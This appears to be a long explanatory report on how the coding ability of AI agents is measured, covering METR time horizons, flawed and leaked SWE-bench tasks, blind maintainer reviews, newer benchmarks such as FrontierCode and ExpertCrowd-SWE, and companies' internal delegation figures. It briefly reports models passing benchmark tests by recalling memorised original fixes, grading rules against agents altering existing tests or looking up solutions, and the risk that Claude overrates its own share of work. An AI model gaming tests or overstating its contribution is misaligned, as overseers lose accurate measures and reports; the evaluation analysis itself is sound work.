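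### A forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she started from Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

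By 5 March Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks of it. She didn't take that number literally, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She also noted that agents had already done some very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

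On the published figures, the January forecast did better than the March one. The 27 hours in the November update is just above her January median. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still inside her January range. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the March forecast, because that forecast was about tasks like those in METR's old suite, and METR has since moved to harder ones. Her doubts about the noisy 12-hour figure were well founded, and a forecaster who had ignored it and stayed with the trend would have come closer.

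Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them separately. Fixing a single bug is hard to divide up, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a month-long software project usually splits into parts for different people, and a project of several years almost always does. If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make continued progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others writing code.

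She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that no task list captures. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as difficult just because it is large.

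## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR's time horizons depend on programs that mark each task as a success or a failure. Most benchmarks of coding agents on real software are also scored automatically. They take a bug from an actual project and check the agent's repair with the project's own tests. In a shared project, a maintainer also has to accept the change. Maintainers who reviewed repairs by agents from 2024 and 2025 for METR would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing. Agents have improved since then, and newer benchmarks are designed to grade their code as a maintainer would, but it is still hard to say what a good engineer would score on them.

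### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the design that many later benchmarks copied. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that someone on the project has already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's files from before the fix, and has to edit the files to resolve the issue.

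One task is to stop Django, a framework for building websites, from accepting usernames that end in a line break. The original fix changed the end of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z` in two places, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. A test for this fix would check that Django rejects such a username, so it would fail on the old code and pass on the new.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from merged changes that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only tasks where the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. The agent's code must pass those tests and the project's older ones.

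This method produces thousands of realistic tasks at little cost. But the project's programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and another correct fix may look quite different.

### From 2% to 80%

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Some of the failures came from flawed tests, which required details that the issue never mentioned or gave different results on different operating systems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best models resolved 40% to 52% of the Verified tasks in early 2025, 70% to 75% by that August, and 80.9% by February 2026. Part of the rise from 2% came from removing bad tasks, but most of it must be real improvement, since the score on the same 500 tasks nearly doubled in about a year.

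OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. If nobody could pass those 82 fairly, the highest legitimate score on the benchmark would be 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that.

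Most of the faulty tests were too narrow. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too wide. The original change behind one task fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the agent saw only one.

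A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't named in the issue, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from Django's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about the tasks, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording for some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised models' scores.

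The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since leaked answers can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's own model was one of the three that had memorised answers, and Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after only a few months, when its second audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes through were the main fault in only 4% to 9% of the tasks, so in more than 20% the fault probably made the task unfairly hard. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of these unfairly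 hard tasks too, whether through luck, memory or a good guess about what the test writer wanted.

### What reviewers thought of code that passed

In 2025 METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

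Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't properly resolve the issue. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, a third of the 1.3 hours maintainers had needed for a whole job. So even a change that nobody would merge might have saved an engineer time, if finding its faults didn't take too long. Both projects have very strict standards, and METR expects agents to do better on less demanding ones.

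The second study, METR (2026), used real maintainers and a much larger sample. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes.

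METR treats the 68% as a measure of how much reviewers disagree, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The 95% interval for the human rate runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in that example could be between 42% and 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Some conditions also favoured the AI models. METR removed their leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. In the 2025 study, every passing change had missing tests as a fault.

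The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or was badly written. The mix of reasons shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would have failed the tests with the earlier model were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

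Hiding the author was important because knowing who wrote a change can affect how reviewers judge it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the project's automatic checks. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 146 people rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,214 proposed changes on GitHub and found that the outcome depended most on who submitted them. Acceptance rates from everyday projects therefore partly reflect how much reviewers trust the submitter, so they can't show by themselves whose code is better.

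### Whether agents would pass after revision

METR warns that its study doesn't compare people and AI on equal terms. The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments, while human contributors usually get comments and try again. The 47 human changes were finished versions that had already been through review, so 68% probably overstates how often maintainers accept people's first drafts. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) finds that projects merged 78.9% of 199,343 human-written changes to code that sets up servers and other infrastructure, but that figure also includes changes that people revised after review.

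Many of the rejected changes needed more than a quick correction. The maintainers estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. When METR counted every change that was at least 80% of the way there as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores. Some of the faults do look easy to fix. An agent that has forgotten the documentation may only need a reminder, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with quality and project standards.

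Revision also takes up the maintainer's time. If maintainers accepted half of an agent's changes at each round of review and the agent revised the rest, two rounds of revision would raise the share accepted from 50% to 87.5%. But 100 changes would then need 175 reviews (100 + 50 + 25), or two for each change merged. A contributor whose work is accepted 80% of the time at each round needs only 1.25. Letting agents revise wouldn't reduce the number of reviews per merged change unless they also wrote better first drafts.

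The larger study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how today's agents would do. Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with models from late 2026. The best evidence about those models comes from benchmarks designed to grade code as a maintainer would.

### FrontierCode

In June 2026 Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark of this kind called FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers from 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also decided which faults would make them refuse a change. Any of these faults reduces the score to zero, while smaller ones only lower it.

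The grading includes several checks that SWE-bench lacks. The agent usually has to write its own tests, and the grader runs them on the old code, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't be testing the fix. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a language model judges style and design against written criteria. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another language model can adapt the hidden tests when an agent has chosen a different but reasonable name.

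In one task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning, but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Ordinary tests wouldn't catch this, but the maintainer considered it serious enough to block the change.

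Opus 4.8 had the best results in June, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more conditions that can block a change. Many of the new conditions test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On the previous version, Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and Grok 4.7 47.6%, so the stricter grading lowered the weaker model's score much more.

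The share of acceptable changes must be at least as high as the 45.5% score, because a change that clears every blocking condition can still lose points for smaller faults. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells an agent and benefits if customers judge agents by the standards it has set. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, runs its own version with 132 of the tasks and gives zero to attempts that looked up the solution.

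### ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that gives partial credit, which makes it easier to see how close agents come. Engineers wrote its 100 new change requests for code they knew well, across 87 projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, but the engineers' own solutions change a median of 471 lines, compared with an average of about 17 lines for the human fixes in METR's SWE-bench sample.

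The median request has ten weighted criteria, and a program checks nearly all of them. Failing an essential criterion caps the score at a level such as 60%. On 14 of the tasks, breaking a basic rule, such as the one against changing the project's existing tests, reduces the score to zero. On one of these tasks with a 60% cap, an agent that meets criteria worth 85% of the points scores 85% if it meets every essential criterion, 60% if it misses one, and zero if it changes the existing tests.

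Seven models attempted each task five times, without internet access:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. This mostly reflects inconsistency, because Opus 5.5 by itself earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks. An engineer who can run several attempts and recognise a complete solution would get more from Opus 5.5, while someone who can run only one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra for its consistency. The difference between their average scores is within the margin of error.

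All seven models failed some of the same tasks. On one, which was to add a new export format to a compiler for cryptographic programs, they all scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. On a different task, about what happens when a user cancels a running job, Opus 5.5 scored zero five times, while the generally much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. These failures don't follow a simple scale of difficulty, so an engineer can't easily predict which tasks are safe to hand over.

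The makers chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so Opus 5.5 would probably score well above its 67.3% on an ordinary week's requests. However, Vrdoljak and colleagues reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. Counting those 27 as zeros would lower its average to roughly 64%. The makers work for Toptal, which runs a network of more than 30,000 freelance experts and would benefit if AI companies paid for more tasks written by experts.

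### Real-SWE and private code

Models have probably seen the code of public projects in training, even when the tasks are new. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids this by using code that the company licenses from private businesses. In one task, a billing service sends every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate for the customer's address from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are always exempt. The agent also has to report the sale to the tax service once the invoice is paid. It has to work out most of these requirements from one dense paragraph and the existing code.

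Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its attempts in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra completed 33.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each, so the two models differ by four attempts out of 80. If a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time, the repeated attempts add little information, and the margin of error on 38.8% could be as large as 30 points either way.

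Specific Labs licenses private code as part of its business, so it has an interest in showing that such code tests something public code doesn't. The results fit that claim but don't prove it. Fable 5.1 scored lower on Real-SWE than on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but Real-SWE gives no partial credit. Measured by complete solutions, the private tasks were easier for the model, which earned full credit in only 8.6% of its ExpertCrowd-SWE runs.

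### What a human engineer would score

ExpertCrowd-SWE has no human baseline, so a score of 67.3% can't be read as two-thirds of what a person can do. The author's solution to every task scores 100% because the software that builds the tasks rejects any task where it doesn't. The same engineer wrote the request, the solution and the grading criteria, with no time limit and with help from reviewers, and no second engineer was given the request to attempt.

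A second engineer would almost certainly score less than 100%. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found edge cases that the original had missed. Some of those original changes might fail the benchmark, even though people who knew the code well wrote and accepted them.

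As on FrontierCS 2, full credit is hard to get because a solution must meet every condition. On a task with ten criteria, an engineer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would score 90% on average, far more than Opus 5.5, but would get full credit only 35% of the time, not far above the model's 26.6%. A person might therefore beat the model clearly on partial credit but only narrowly on complete solutions.

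The result would also depend on the time limit and on how well the engineer knew the code. Opus 5.5 took a median of 80 minutes per task, including grading. In METR's 2025 study, the human changes averaged more than 500 lines, slightly more than the median here, and took maintainers 1.3 hours (78 minutes). If the ExpertCrowd-SWE requests took about as long, a maintainer would finish in around the same time as the model, and a newcomer who was 5 to 18 times slower, like METR's contractors, would need 6.5 to 23 hours. The requests probably take longer, since the makers picked them for difficulty.

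So a newcomer who had to stop after 80 minutes would probably still be reading the code, and would score far below 67%. With two or three working days, a good engineer could probably finish most of the tasks and might well do better than Opus 5.5. These are guesses, but testing them wouldn't be very expensive. The makers have published 24 of the tasks, and hiring two engineers for each, at 15 hours per attempt and $100 an hour, would cost about $72,000.

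## Work that companies hand to agents

Testers usually choose benchmark tasks because a program can mark them or because they are hard for current models. Companies whose staff use agents all day can also look at delegated tasks, which employees give to agents because they want the work done. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best public models succeed about half the time at jobs that take people 27 hours. Agents seem to be less reliable on everyday work, but the two figures also measure different things.

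### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in September, and OpenAI's second report of the same name (2026) followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks completed without human intervention:

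| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. Writing this code is ordinary, demanding software engineering, so the 25% may be a better measure of how agents compare with engineers than the overall average.

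The human side of these figures is hypothetical, because nobody timed a person on the tasks or knows how often OpenAI's own staff would have succeeded. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded. In the September report, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. If a fifth of all tasks had unclear outcomes, a 46% success rate on the rest would mean that agents completed between 37% and 57% of all tasks, depending on how many of the unclear ones succeeded. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so this uncertainty may have changed.

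The figures also depend on what counts as an intervention. A researcher might step in because the agent is stuck, to supply a fact missing from the request, or because they have changed their mind about what they want. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that had still been true in October, agents would have completed more than 70% of such tasks, counting those where they had help. The real figure is probably lower, since agents seem to need less help than they did in the spring.

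OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours that an agent does without help, because OpenAI's goal allowed for human direction and didn't specify how often the system had to succeed.

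### What a 46% success rate is worth

Giving an agent a job it will probably fail can still save time. Suppose a job would take a researcher three hours and a failed attempt is useless. At a 46% success rate, delegating the job saves an average of 83 minutes (0.46 × 180), before subtracting the time it takes to describe the job and check the result. At March's 23%, the saving was only 41 minutes, which careful description and checking could easily use up. For a six-hour job at 35%, the saving is 126 minutes, so the longer job can be the better one to delegate even though the agent is more likely to fail.

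This calculation assumes that the researcher can recognise a failure. A monitoring agent that misses a fault could waste days of computation, and a hidden bug in serving code might take longer to diagnose than the code would take to write. Delegation can therefore save much more time on one kind of work than on another with the same success rate.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but running time is weak evidence of how much of the output was good.

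At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October. That is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, the agents cost $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. A company paying full price would need to consider what another engineer could do for the same money, which the success rates don't measure.

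OpenAI asked 101 people how much the agents were worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If everyone on a team of ten contributes equally, this implies that six people with agents get at least as much done as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much each. However, this estimate is based on answers to a hypothetical question.

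### Whether the agents improved or the work changed

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents. People learn which jobs agents are good at and can hand them more of those. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring training runs and writing serving code, and agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 36%. If it grows to 40%, the rate rises to about 47%, though the agents are no better at either job.

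OpenAI's September report provides some evidence of a shift like this. It classified the text that agents produced between January and August by kind of work. Every kind grew, and the report highlights the increases in monitoring and technical help. Measuring tasks by how long they take a person may also make monitoring look harder than it is. A person who watches a training run for six hours spends much of that time waiting.

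Researchers may also have started to give agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. The September report found that they were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change among outside users of Codex, where the share of individual users who sent it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI sorts tasks by length, which removes much of the effect of longer requests but wouldn't account for harder tasks of the same length.

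Most of the rise is probably real. The success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other, and models improved quickly over the same months on benchmarks with fixed tasks. OpenAI could test this more directly by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

The writer Ramez Naam used the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's time horizons, and forecasts based on them, greatly overstate what agents can do at work. According to Naam, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

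Naam takes Google's figures from the model card (a document describing a model and its test results) for Gemini 4 Argon. For METR's horizons, he uses estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Given two models with known ECI scores and horizons, one can estimate a third model's horizon from its score. Because METR didn't measure the longer horizon directly, the 33 and 41 are ratios between an estimate and an observation.

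The essay also compares the companies' horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Naam puts that estimate at 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same company figures for the smaller ratios, the estimates behind them were about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model (33 × 12 minutes) and 6.2 hours for Google's (41 × 9 minutes).

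Twelve minutes may seem hard to square with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, but the two figures fit together fairly well. METR's success curve has two adjustable numbers, so OpenAI's two time bands are just enough to fix it. Placing the bands at their geometric midpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
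| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, but it is very sensitive to small errors. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the curve would give an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, or about 10 minutes if they had succeeded at 37%. Measuring the horizon directly would require good data on tasks that take a few minutes.

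Naam also says that the horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The table supports this at 80% success, where the horizon barely changed between March and October. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report for METR's tasks. The gap between METR's horizon and OpenAI's is also smaller at 50%, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. If these curves are roughly right, agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

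### Testing the 33-fold gap

Naam's largest ratios rely on an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September, which looks far too high. METR's November update gives the best public models a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, and their 80% horizon should be much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. At the same proportion, a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours, which is 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times.

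The smaller ratios are harder to check because they depend on which models each company's staff used. But METR measured an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February. To reach 6.6 hours by October, the 80% horizon would have had to double about every three months. That is possible, but it is faster than the growth rate METR estimated for the 50% horizon. In an addendum, Naam responds to critics who say the ECI might not be the ideal measure, and they seem to be right about that.

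METR's and OpenAI's task lengths may assume different levels of familiarity with the code. METR's come mostly from contractors who are new to the code. OpenAI describes its measure as the estimated time a human would take, and its researchers often know the code. On the issues METR gave to both groups, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, adjusting for this would cut the 33-fold gap to between two- and seven-fold. Agents would still look just as unreliable to the people who delegate to them, because those people care how long the job would take if they did it themselves.

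The speed ratio comes from a small number of issues in METR's own software, so there is little basis for applying it to all of OpenAI's research. A language model's estimate might also reflect a typical skilled engineer rather than the person who sent the request. OpenAI could settle this by having its staff complete a random sample of the tasks themselves.

**Impossible tasks.** Naam also objects in the addendum that some delegated tasks may be impossible. METR's tasks come with enough information to finish them, but a researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a bug that has already disappeared, or to make an idea work when it can't. An agent's failure at such a task doesn't show that an engineer would do better.

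Even a modest share of impossible tasks greatly lowers an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, an agent that completed all the rest would succeed on exactly 80%. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October figures would raise the success rates from 46% to 57.5% and from 35% to about 44%, and the fitted 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would rise to about 26 minutes. Nobody has published the real share, and OpenAI may already have removed some of these tasks by excluding uncertain outcomes.

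METR gives its contractors and agents the same written instructions. At a company, the person making the request may forget to mention that last week's results are unreliable or that another team is about to replace part of the code. A new employee could ask, but if an agent asks, the reply might count as an intervention, and the task would no longer be an unassisted success.

This would be a poor reason to call the agent unskilled, but preparing complete instructions for a two-hour task can take the researcher a good part of two hours. METR's time horizons don't include this work because METR prepares the instructions before the test starts.

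**Which tasks get delegated.** If researchers do the easy jobs themselves and delegate the ones they couldn't do, agents will look worse than they would on a random sample of the work. Retrying can have the same effect. Suppose agents complete 70 of 100 tasks on the first attempt, and researchers send the other 30 back twice more without success. If each attempt counts separately, the success rate is 70 out of 160, or 44%. But researchers may also keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make agents look better. The direction of the bias isn't obvious, and it may differ between teams.

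Errors in the time estimates put some long jobs among the short ones and some short jobs among the long ones, which makes the success curve shallower. This shortens the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one, and OpenAI's data show this pattern. METR's results should be less affected, because it has timed people on most of its tasks.

Some critics suggested to Naam that Anthropic's agents might be much better than those at OpenAI and Google. That can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because both compare a company's own model with the horizon that its benchmark scores predict. It might explain part of the larger ratios, which use the best model from any company. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check.

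These adjustments overlap, so multiplying them together would remove too much of the gap. But the benchmark estimate and the difference in human times could each account for a large part of it, and neither has much to do with agents' skill relative to engineers'. Naam's argument is stronger on what a manager should expect. A manager who reads an extrapolated horizon of 6.6 hours and starts delegating six-hour jobs will find that agents fail at far more than one in five of them. OpenAI's own figure for tasks of that length is about two failures in three.

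### What Anthropic's percentages count

Anthropic has published figures for Claude's share of its work, which sound more impressive but are not success rates. In an October securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

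The share of code written by agents measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. An engineer might spend a day working out why a payment system sometimes charges people twice, then tell an agent to change four lines. The agent would have written all of the code for the fix. A compiler likewise writes all the machine code in most programs, but this isn't evidence that it is a better engineer than the person using it.

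The share can also rise without any work passing from people to agents. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines of code a day starts using an agent to add 900 lines a day of tests that nobody had time to write before. The agent's share rises from zero to 90%, while the engineer still writes 100 lines a day. The 90% doesn't measure how valuable the tests are or whether the engineer could have written better ones. It also excludes attempts that the engineer threw away.

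The figure makes it very unlikely that most agent-written code is useless, because Anthropic's engineers have to work with the code they accept and would hardly accept so much of it if it were. But they can correct the agent, ask for another version or reject its work, so the accepted code is the product of both the engineers and the agent.

The 26% is a better measure of how much work agents do, because it weights tasks by human working time. Suppose a team makes ten changes in a week. Agents write nine that would each take a person half an hour, and an engineer spends 24 hours on the tenth. Agents have done 90% of the work by number of changes, but 16% by human time (4.5 hours out of 28.5). A company could therefore truthfully report both of Anthropic's figures at about the same time.

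The Rundown AI explains that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made the final decision but had much less to do than someone who dictates four lines.

A measure with a threshold can exaggerate the pace of change. If Claude went from doing 45% of every task to doing 55%, the share of tasks it led could jump from zero to 100%. A smaller version of this effect may have contributed to the actual rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the index, so the result would be inflated if it tends to overrate its own part in the work.

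Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it would imply a fairly small gain in speed. If tasks led by Claude took no human time, staff would have only the other 74% of the work to do, and all of the work would get done about 1.35 times as fast. Supervising Claude takes time, so the real gain from those tasks is smaller, though Claude may also save time on the other 74%.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers the whole company's progress, which depends on computing power and new ideas as well as engineering.

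Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though it says that agents are automating some parts and people remain involved. Google and Anthropic may be at different stages. But faster coding also does little to speed up the whole process if researchers then have to wait for a training run or decide which experiment to try next. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote between January and August.

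## Long projects, unclear requirements and judgement

When an employee delegates a task to an agent, someone has usually decided what the result should be. On a long project, an engineer may have to work that out with several colleagues who disagree, and a poor choice in the first week may do no visible harm until the sixth month. This work resembles correspondence chess, where people held out longest against engines, although the rules of chess are known from the start. Agents can now do large parts of such projects, but they often leave something out and fail to detect the omission.

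### Finding out what to build

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a test of 101 development assignments, each in a different real project. The agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and each know only part of what the agent needs. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts from a handover note of about 200 words. The requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, and there are also chat logs, old proposals and several versions of the same documents, some of which conflict. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, write and test the code, and report what it has done. It completes an assignment only if its code passes every hidden test.

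Cornelißen gives these results for the three best of the eleven models:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An agent can pass most of the tests and still complete almost no assignments, as a hypothetical example shows. A shop wants customers to be able to pay partly with a gift card, and the assignment has ten requirements with four tests each. A document from last year says that refunds always go to the bank card, but the colleague in charge of refunds knows that the rule has changed and that money should go back to whichever card it came from. An agent that follows the old document but gets everything else right fails the four refund tests and passes the other 36. It hasn't completed the assignment, and the shop can't use its code until someone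 finds the mistake. An agent that made one such mistake on every assignment would pass 90% of the tests and complete none of the assignments.

Missing information explains only part of the result. Xuan also reports a version of the evaluation in which Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra got the complete requirements at the start. Their test pass rates each rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither completed more assignments.

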